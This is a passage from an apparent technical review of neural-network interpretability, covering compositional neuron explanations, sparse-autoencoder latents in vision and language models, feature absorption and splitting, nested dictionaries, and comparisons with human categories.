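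Their unit 106 is an example. Its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Adding "pitch" and "volleyball court" raises the IoU to 0.12. The formula with ten labels reaches 0.17 by joining eight kinds of sports ground, including tennis courts and baseball fields, and excluding football fields and railings. The exclusions can remove only places that one of the eight labels already covers, presumably such as a pitch in a picture of a football field. A person might summarise the formula as "sports grounds, except for football". The unit is therefore much broader than "bullring" and a little narrower than "sports ground". But if precision and recall were equal, an IoU of 0.17 would mean about 29% for each, so more than two thirds of the places where the unit fires would lie outside the formula.

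### Does a long formula describe a concept?

A higher IoU is weak evidence that a unit represents a compositional concept. The search includes single labels, so allowing more labels cannot lower the best score it finds. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) reports that formulas with three labels had a higher IoU than single labels for 99.8% of the units in ResNet-18. The paper proposes a different measure, which takes the images that contain something the label covers and calculates the share in which the unit fires on at least part of it. On this measure, the single label did better for 56% of the same units, and the average score fell as formulas grew longer.

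Whereas IoU favours long descriptions, detection accuracy favours short ones, because it is a form of recall. Suppose a unit fires on 90 of 100 images of bullrings and on 60 of 100 images of tennis courts. "Bullring" scores 90% and "bullring OR tennis court" scores 75%, although the formula describes the unit's scope better. When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose among the candidate formulas, 438 of the 512 units received a single label. The scores of these labels were also less closely related to how accurately the network classified images. Neither IoU nor detection accuracy shows whether the parts of a formula belong together.

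Mu and Andreas addressed that question by looking. They inspected 128 randomly chosen units together with their ten-label formulas, and judged that 40 of them (31%) fired for at least some unrelated things. The other 88 were of three kinds:

- For 50 units, the labels were related in meaning, as with several kinds of tower. These units were broader than any one of their labels.
- For 28, the images had something in common that the labels did not reveal. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" reads like a random mixture, but the unit responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
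- The last 10 were narrower than a label, such as water that is not blue.

This is one of the few attempts to count how units relate to words, but it has no category for a plain match with one label. It also depends on whether the viewer can find a common theme. Someone who read only the formula for the vertical-rails unit would probably have counted it as a mixture.

The formulas may also not be the highest-scoring ones, because a beam search can discard a promising start too early. With 1,105 labels and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to cover them all without computing every score. For each partial formula, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below the best score found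 so far, the algorithm drops the formula and all its extensions. They found that where labels overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best available, which makes the details of published formulas less reliable. The new algorithm maximises the same score, though, so its best formula can still be an accidental mixture.

### Choosing the vocabulary

All these methods depend on someone having marked the right things at the right level of detail. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, found SAE latents that fired on the mast of a ship and on the blaze of a dog (the pale stripe on its face). The annotators of a standard dataset had not marked the mast, and the parts they had marked on the dog were larger than the blaze. English has words for both, but a method restricted to the dataset's labels would miss the mast and could describe the blaze only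 as part of something larger.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the areas of an image that match the user's words. The user can supply several vocabularies, such as one each for whole objects, parts and colours, and the search selects the level of detail that best fits each unit. After seeing the results, the user can add or remove words and run the search again.

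The machine's markings were about as useful as human ones. La Rosa and Gilpin divided the activity of 512 units into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for the best formula of up to three words for each range. In the weakest range, the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.212 with the machine's markings and 0.219 with human ones. In the strongest range, it was 0.079 with the machine's markings and 0.070 with human ones.

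Even when any words can go on the list, the results still depend on which ones are chosen. The segmentation model labels each pixel with the listed word that fits best. If the list includes "dog" but not "wolf", the model may well mark wolves as dogs, and a unit that fires on both would then seem to match "dog".

### Annotating 6,600 latents by eye

A vision transformer is a newer type of network that cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation for each one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the annotation of 6,600 SAE latents, 200 from each layer of three such models. One model had learned from labelled photographs, one (CLIP) from images with captions, and one (DINOv2) from images alone. For each latent, the annotators looked at the images and the individual patches that activated it most strongly. They needed the patches because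 latents in the early layers often fire on a single patch, so the whole image says little about them. They sorted the latents into eleven categories:

| Category | What the annotators saw |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A geometric shape, such as a circle |
| Colour | A constant colour or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | A repeating pattern |
| Object | A concrete thing or part of one, such as the sky or a dog's nose |
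| Semantic | A higher-level concept, even if no single word describes it |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the frame, whatever the image shows |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual similarity that fits no other category |
| Polysemantic | Several groups of patches or images with different content |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing in common |

In all three models, the early layers mostly contain latents for simple properties such as colours and lines, and the share of object and semantic latents grows towards the output. Object names are therefore a reasonable standard of comparison only in the later layers.

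The researchers also tested whether latents are easier to understand than single units. For each layer, they mixed displays of both, 640 in total, and rated them without knowing which was which. A display scored 1 if the viewer could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 otherwise. Sixteen non-expert students did the same. Both groups gave latents higher scores than units in every layer. These ratings show that people could see a pattern, but not that a word has the same scope as the latent. Establishing that is harder and requires experiments on naming.

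Scores were lower in the middle layers than at either end. Latents there often represented things that viewers found hard to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects, or vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet in the distance. People don't usually look for these things in a photograph, but they have phrases for both, so a latent with a low score can still represent something people have words for. The researchers also found that, for some latents, the images made the pattern clear but it was still hard to describe concisely.

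One semantic latent, in layer 5, fires on the foreheads of various animals even though they look quite different. If one counts image patches, it only partly overlaps with the word "dog", since it covers a small part of a dog and a similar part of other species. If one counts whole images, it is probably broader than "dog", because it should fire on most pictures that show a dog's face and on pictures of other animals too. The phrase "animal forehead" fits better than any species name. Testing how well it fits would require checking human foreheads and looking for animals whose foreheads don't activate the latent.

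Other latents are narrow in ways that no ordinary word would capture. One in the first layer fires on an L-shaped corner only if the corner falls within a single patch of the image grid, not if it straddles two. Each curve latent in an early layer fires on curves at a particular angle, and together these latents cover all angles, somewhat like the tiling that SAEs produce on a circle.

To see how such pieces combine, the researchers traced the three most important latents in each layer for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. In the first six layers, these mainly represented the colour green. Latents for round shapes appeared next, then latents for round fruit, and then one that fired only for Granny Smiths. All but the last are broader than the class name "Granny Smith". The Granny Smith latent appears late, close to the output, which the model had learned to match to labels that include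 "Granny Smith".

### Textures and other partial cues

A texture latent responds to a repeating surface pattern, such as ripples, wherever it occurs. It usually covers only part of a class. For example, a latent for striped fur would fire on a tabby cat's flank but not on its eyes, and not on a white cat at all. It may also fire on other striped animals, in which case it overlaps with "cat" but also extends beyond it.

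Psychologists have found that people commonly use a few hundred words for textures, many of which overlap in meaning, and Bhushan, Rao and Lohse compiled a list of 98. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) reduced this list to 47 for their Describable Textures Dataset, the source of Broden's texture labels. They left out "corrugated" because it describes the shape of a surface, and "messy" because it need not refer to anything visible. They also merged near-synonyms such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed". A unit that fired only on corkscrew patterns would look narrower than its label, even though English has a word for those patterns.

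Texture words do not match categories of objects or materials either. Cimpoi and colleagues note that leaves and marble can both be veined, but some marble is not. People also disagree about how to apply these words, so the researchers combined five judgements for each annotation. Broden has 584 labels for objects and 47 for textures, so it is much better suited to finding object detectors than to describing what a texture detector responds to.

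A network can recognise a class by adding up several partial cues. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built image classifiers in which the score for each class is exactly the sum of contributions from SAE latents. In one example, a latent for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Other latents, such as one for wheels, contributed to several classes. A texture latent can contribute in the same way.

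Researchers have disputed how much networks rely on texture since Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). The study used style transfer, which combines the outlines of one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. This suggested that the network had learned something closer to "elephant skin" than to "elephant".

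Geirhos and colleagues changed the preference by training the same type of network on photographs whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested a network that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 93% for the unrestricted network. Very small details are therefore enough to identify many of the classes.

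*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised several objections to the experiment with mixed images. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The style transfer spread the texture over the background, so the texture took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

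Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed the image to reduce texture. They also cut the image into tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles to disrupt overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

| Information reduced | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
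|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |

By this test, the standard network depended mainly on local shape. The comparison between the rows is not quite fair, however, because Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles removed more than 80% of the shape information. Their further tests support the conclusion, since networks did better with only shape left than with only texture. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture. Many of the classes in those images, such as fields and residential areas, look like repeating patterns from above.

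In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the older mixed images were often unrecognisable. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the correct shape in 4% of cases and the correct texture in 21%. People also disagreed about the textures, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

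Kim and colleagues made new images that contain only shape or only texture, for which people's agreement was 0.98 and 0.80. They measured how high the correct label ranked among the network's answers and computed

texture preference = texture score / (shape score + texture score).

For ResNet-50 this was 0.49, which indicates almost no bias, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But the new test measures whether a network can use shape or texture alone, while the older images combined conflicting shape and texture in one picture. Kim and colleagues also selected ten classes for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as strawberries, which makes a balanced result more likely.

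The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture now looks too strong. But local shapes are also much smaller than whole objects, so the newer results are still consistent with networks relying heavily on features that cover only part of a class.

### Features that fire beside the object

DINOv2 learned without labels or captions, so no category word guided its training. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on its activations. They then measured how much each latent matters when a simple classifier uses DINOv2's activations to recognise object classes. For each class, they multiplied the latent's average activity by the dot product of its direction and the classifier's weights for that class.

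For many classes, one of the most important latents fired almost everywhere except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, it was active on the surrounding grass and sky but not on the rabbit. It stopped firing when the researchers removed the rabbit from the image, so it was not a background detector. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Such a latent represents something like "this patch is not the rabbit, but there is a rabbit in the picture".

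How well a feature matches a word can depend on whether one counts patches or images, and "Elsewhere" latents are an extreme case. A perfect "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits would match the word "rabbit" exactly when counted by image, but its precision would be zero when counted by patch. Network Dissection compares areas, so it would never label such a latent "rabbit" and might well label it "grass". A person looking at a heatmap of the latent's activity could also conclude that the classifier relies on the background, even though the activity depends on the rabbit.

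A transformer can produce such features because its layers exchange information between patches. A latent can therefore fire on one part of an image because of something in another part. For example, the activation for a patch of grass can represent something about a rabbit at the other end of the picture. Covering parts of the image and checking whether the latent stays active can show which parts make it fire.

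Other tasks used different latents. In segmentation, where a classifier assigns each patch to a kind of object, the 50 most important latents all fired along the edges of things as different as animal ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Much like the forehead latent, these border latents respond to objects with different names. "Edge" or "outline" describes them as a group, but is probably too broad for any one of them.

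Besides image patches, DINOv2 processes a few extra tokens, called registers, which do not correspond to any part of the image. Several hundred latents fired only on registers. They represented properties of the whole scene, such as motion blur, lighting or distortion by a wide-angle lens. People have words for many of these properties, but a method that compares marked areas could not match the latents to those words, because the latents have no location in the image.

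Fel and colleagues also doubt that directions are the right way to describe DINOv2's concepts. They propose that an activation combines several mixtures of typical examples, so a patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around a typical example instead of a direction that extends indefinitely. Human categories also have more and less typical members. If they are right about DINOv2, a latent with a single threshold can only roughly capture the scope of such a concept.

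### Whether the model uses the feature as described

A good match between a feature and a word does not show that the model uses the feature. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection. A unit may fire exactly where people see lamps and still have no effect on the network's answer.

Mu and Andreas found that the relationship between well-fitting formulas and accuracy differed between two networks. Their image network was more accurate when units with well-fitting formulas were active, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units that formulas described best in the language network responded to superficial clues, such as how many words the two sentences shared, so a unit can be easy to describe because the model has learned a crude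 shortcut.

Removing a feature gives better evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a test on seven classes for which a model relied on misleading clues. For example, photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and a latent that the researchers labelled "graffiti" contributed to the model's score for "freight car". For each class, they found the misleading latent by examining a single image, then switched that latent off. They measured how well the model could tell images of the class from images that contained only the misleading clue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching off the latents raised the average score from 0.854 to 0.904 and barely changed overall accuracy. A method that analysed all the training images for each class reached 0.917.

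This shows that the model used those latents, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are right. If the "graffiti" latent also fired on posters and painted logos, switching it off could have helped just as much. Similarly, the "yellow" latent's 4.3% share of the school bus score is exact, but someone chose the word "yellow" by looking at pictures. The DINOv2 importance scores describe a classifier that researchers added afterwards, so they do not show how DINOv2 itself uses an "Elsewhere" latent. Supporting the label "graffiti" would require testing the latent on freight cars with rust, posters and company logos, and on walls with graffiti too faint to appear among the images that activate it most strongly.

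## Feature dictionaries of different sizes: splitting, absorption and hierarchy

If a dictionary is too small for the concepts a model represents, it has to leave some out or combine several in one latent, and if it is too large, the extra latents stay unused or duplicate others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this the granularity problem. In the toy models, the scope of the latents changed with both the size of the dictionary and the sparsity penalty. This is a reason to doubt that some intermediate size would give one latent per word, though the granularity problem suggests that one might. Researchers have since compared dictionaries trained on the activations of real models.

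### Spelling as a test with known answers

Measuring a latent's recall requires knowing every input to which a word applies, and for most words people disagree about some of those inputs. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by using spelling, because a computer can check whether any token made of English letters starts with S. The language model Gemma 2 2B can also name the first letter of a new word after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T".

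For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and tested it on a fifth of the tokens, which they had held out. They then took existing SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and picked the latent whose encoder weights pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly. They scored both the probe and the latent with F1, which combines precision and recall:

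F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81, which is equivalent to an IoU of 0.68.

The kind of error depended on sparsity. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active at a time, making them narrower than their labels, and low precision and high recall when many were active, making them broader. The best balance between precision and recall came at roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but it varied from letter to letter. The researchers' choice of sparsity could therefore make a latent for "starts with S" narrower or broader than that phrase, even in the same model.

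The S latent with the F1 of 0.81 did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. Chanin and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The "short" latent's similarity to the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other latent, but had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from it. The model had represented the first letter of "short", but the SAE had put that information in a latent whose label would not include it.

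Feature splitting can be less harmful. In another SAE, one latent fired on words with a capital L and another on words with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to describe. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a special case of splitting, in which one of the parts is "none of the other subcategories".

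Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by finding tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly even though all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted such a token as absorbed if another latent, with some component in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents replace it together. The measure stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then copied the letter to a later token.

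They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some trained on two other language models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, of which 40 were active on average. The absorption rate was 0.49, and the information about each letter was spread over three latents. For first letters, then, using a larger dictionary did not produce latents that match words.

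### Stitching a small dictionary to a large one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied what a dictionary as a whole gains when it grows. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2, to test whether any of them was canonical, meaning that its latents were unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

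Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, but if it rises, the combined SAE is now representing something twice. Testing all combinations would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Inserting a latent usually reduced the error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

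By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. A small dictionary can therefore lack a latent for a familiar phrase because it has too few latents.

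The remaining latents resembled ones that the smaller SAE already had. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several latents, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Training for sparsity encourages such combinations, as in the French cooking example. In Leask and colleagues' example, a small dictionary has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a large one has nine latents, one for each combination. A combination such as "blue square" is narrower than both "blue" and "square".

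If a latent combines simpler features, its direction should be the sum of their directions. To look for these simpler directions, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each original latent. The "Einstein" latent broke down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The "rugby" latent included meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and the latent for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

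A language model wrote these labels, so the researchers tested them. They showed GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five descriptions fitted the original latent. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the meta-latents leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

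A latent with a compound direction can still match a word in scope. The "Einstein" latent could fire on every mention of Einstein and nothing else, and so match the name perfectly. Its direction shows what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. One part of the direction represents words that start with a capital E, which would be expected if the latent had absorbed the first letter, as the "short" latent did.

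Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is canonical. They advise choosing a size that suits the task, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain combinations of features. However, their experiment only shows what happens when a dictionary grows and sparsity stays about the same. The largest of their eight SAEs had a dictionary 128 times the size of the smallest, but the average number of active latents was between 35 and 44 in all eight.

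### Do lost latents come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let an SAE's sparsity change with its size. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few items from a fixed list of "atomic" features. They prove that, under further conditions, an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common of these features, and larger SAEs keep them while adding rarer ones. In their example, someone sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort, but it would make a tree on its own hard to describe. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient when the things to be described vary enough.

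They tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one activation. The SAEs ranged from 512 latents, with 32 active per text, to 131,072 latents, with 128 active. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a counterpart in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text had 26% to 59% of their directions in common. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the share was never above 15%.

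The 70% figure is weaker evidence about scope than it seems, because absorption can leave a latent's direction unchanged while the latent stops firing on some of its cases. Peng and colleagues also compared when latents fired, and found that 60% persisted in one model and 66% in the other. But they counted two latents as a match if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.7, so a latent that fires with constant strength on 10% of inputs could lose nearly half of those cases and still count as a match.

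Persistent latents are not necessarily easy to name, either. Peng and colleagues found that more common latents were more likely to persist. In an evaluation of hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the latents accounting for the most total activation were harder to interpret than others and more often near-duplicates.

Peng and colleagues got more direct evidence on scope from three hierarchies for which they knew the answers: places, biological species and the first letters of words. The table shows recall for latents related to the letter "a" in two of the smaller SAEs.

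| SAE size | Latent | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" | Words with "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0% | 0% | 78% | 3% |

In the larger of these two SAEs, the "a" latent had lost most of its cases to narrower latents, but its F1 rose again at much larger sizes. Across the three hierarchies, both broad and narrow categories had their best average scores in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The largest SAE, with 131,072 latents, also had separate latents for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, and the Transformers toys and films, which had all shared a single latent in the SAE with 4,096.

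This contradicts the idea that latents simply become narrower as dictionaries grow. But the largest SAEs also had more active latents, so size may not explain the recovery. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer lost its cases in the middle of the range. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. Chanin and colleagues also found more absorption in sparser SAEs, but they warn that allowing more active latents lowers precision. The two studies reached different conclusions about size, but neither result refutes the other because they examined different kinds of model, one with an activation for every token and the other with a single activation for a whole text.

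### Nested dictionaries

Another response is to put several sizes into one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues named their version the Matryoshka SAE, after Russian nesting dolls. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on through five nested sizes up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors from all five sizes.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. As before, the activation is *p* + *c*, with *p* for "starts with S" and both vectors of length 1. Suppose the latent for *p* is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the latent for *p* fires, the first group reconstructs *p* and leaves a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss at that stage every time "short" occurs. There is no such penalty when both latents are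 in the same group, because every stage that includes one also includes the other.

Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one for Lily, one for Sue and one for female names in general, which still fired on names that had their own latents.

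On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, and one latent per letter was enough. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. Both SAEs had the same size and average number of active latents, which is strong evidence that the differences came from the training objective.

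*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern, so absorption can't be the whole explanation. Some of the losses may be legitimate, since a latent for "noun directly after *a*" should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words.

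### Birds, angels and pools

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy. Each broad latent has its own small dictionary of narrower latents, which can fire only when the broad one does. In an SAE trained on a language model's activations, a latent for marriage had narrower latents for divorce and engagement under it. Muchane and colleagues concluded from such examples that the design learns a hierarchy of meanings.

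In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this design and five others, including a standard SAE and two Matryoshka versions, on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. For designs without a built-in hierarchy, they treated one latent as the parent of another if the first was usually active when the second was.

On CLIP, most designs produced hierarchies with little beyond two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that nests different numbers of active latents instead of different dictionary sizes. It had more than 1,100 latents at the third level or deeper, although the difference between general and specific was clear only between the first two levels. The Matryoshka version that Bussmann and colleagues had proposed, which nests dictionary sizes, had reduced absorption but did not produce a clear hierarchy.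 Most of its latents were general, and the children were not reliably more specific than their parents.

The built-in hierarchy had a similar weakness. Child latents fired together with their parents, as the design requires, but were hardly ever more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues judged specificity by the similarity of the images that activated each latent. They tested the design on images, while the marriage example came from text, so the design may work better on language.

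They also found a gradual form of absorption, which they call soft absorption. Suppose a "tennis" latent has a value of 0.9 on a picture of a court but only 0.4 on a close-up of a racket, because a "tennis racket" latent fires strongly on the close-up. The parent latent, "tennis", is active on both pictures, so the usual measure does not count this as absorption. At a cut-off of 0.5, however, the close-up falls outside the parent's scope. Someone who read the value as confidence would also conclude that the racket had less to do with tennis than the court did. Both Matryoshka versions remained prone to soft absorption. It is not always a fault for a child latent to fire more strongly than its parent, though, since a picture of an egg may be clear evidence of an egg and weaker evidence of a chicken.

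Some of the hierarchies found in CLIP were sensible. One latent for birds had several kinds of bird under it, including chickens, which divided into roosters, hens and eggs. Angels were also under it, probably because of their wings and feathers. The latent is therefore broader than "bird", and "things with feathered wings" might describe it better.

Another latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These look different and serve different purposes, but people use the word "pool" for both a swimming pool and a game played on a billiard table. Grandien and colleagues think the latent groups them because of the captions in CLIP's training data. The latent follows the word rather than the kind of thing, so it could be an excellent match for "pool" by the usual measures, yet someone who took that label to mean swimming would misunderstand half of what it covers. If the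 captions are responsible, an SAE trained on DINOv2, which learned without captions, should have no such latent.

### Years, weekdays and other continuous concepts

Some concepts, unlike birds and pools, vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studied examples such as years, temperatures and colours, along with cycles such as the days of the week. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each concept lay on a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together.

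An SAE could represent such a shape compactly, with a few latents that are active along all of it and vary in strength. It could also tile the shape, as the SAEs trained on a circle did. The researchers trained five types of SAE, including a Matryoshka version, and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many latents covered overlapping parts of the shape, and accurate reconstruction took far more latents than the shape had dimensions.

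Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with latents for decades and latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year. A decade latent may match an ordinary phrase such as "the 1980s", but a last-digit latent matches a description such as "years ending in 7", which is clear but hardly a category that people use. Individual weekday latents tended to favour particular days, so they came closer to the ordinary names of the days. The exact boundaries depended on the type of SAE.

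A word like "temperature" may therefore correspond to a group of latents. Such groups are hard to find because latents for distant parts of a curve seldom fire together and may not have similar directions. The researchers looked for latents that fired together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not been looking for, which represented how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

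### Is the mismatch in the model or in the dictionary?

A latent that doesn't match a word could reflect how the model divides up the world, or it could be a product of the SAE. One way to tell is to keep the model fixed and change the dictionary. By this test, first-letter absorption clearly comes from the dictionary, since the Matryoshka design nearly eliminated it without any change to the model. The probes support this conclusion because they could detect the first letter of tokens on which the latents failed. A probe alone doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, but the experiment on "short" showed that it does, because removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect on the answer.

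The opposite test keeps the type of SAE fixed and changes the model. Grandien and colleagues found similar strengths and weaknesses on all three image models, and concluded that the difficulty lies mainly in how people train SAEs. That conclusion is reasonable for how parent and child latents fire together, but it doesn't show where a latent's content comes from. The "pool" latent, for example, probably reflects something CLIP itself learned.

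Researchers can also intervene on the model without using a dictionary. In the study of continuous concepts, they gradually moved Llama's activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Similar experiments worked for colours and temperatures. The continuous shape is therefore part of the model and affects what it does, while the tiles are how the SAE represents that shape.

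It is less clear why the adjective latents were lost. Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that about 60% of the lost latents had been active in the middle of the model. On the noun itself, most of these had faded to around zero, with no sign of strong suppression. The model may have finished using that information, or a small shift in the activation may have pushed the latents below their thresholds. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions explains all the losses. They also found that sorting everyday nouns by raw activations often matched human categories slightly better than sorting them by their sets of active latents, so the dictionary seems to lose some of the match with human categories.

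Peng and colleagues take the persistence of directions as support for a fixed list of features in the model. Even if they are right, the features on it need not match words. They point out that nearly all languages have words for certain concepts, such as "river", "knee" and "to drink", and suggest that pressure to describe things efficiently might explain this. They did not compare their latents with those words, so this is an analogy.

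Continuous concepts are a problem for a fixed list of features, because SAEs of different sizes could divide the same curve in different places. If they do, latents for years and colours should persist across sizes less often than latents for discrete things such as species. About 30% of the directions in Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents were missing from at least one larger SAE, and those would be a good place to look for latents that each cover one segment of a curve.

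## Category systems of models and people compared

An SAE presents a model's categories one latent at a time, and its size and sparsity affect where the boundaries fall. Researchers can avoid choosing these settings by comparing whole category systems, testing whether a model sorts several hundred words or pictures as people do. Some studies examine representation (how the model's activations group the items), and others examine behaviour (which word the model outputs). Activations have agreed with people best on very broad distinctions, whereas outputs have agreed best at Rosch's basic level, the level of "dog" and "chair".

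### Clustering words by their activations

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from three psychology experiments of the 1970s. Two were Rosch's, and the third was the 1978 study in which students disagreed about bookends. The data include 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories, such as "bird" and "furniture", and people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

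For each item, the researchers took the model's input vector for the word, which is the same in every context, and the activations at every layer for a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then grouped the items with k-means, setting the number of groups, *K*, to the number of human categories. The algorithm starts with *K* centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

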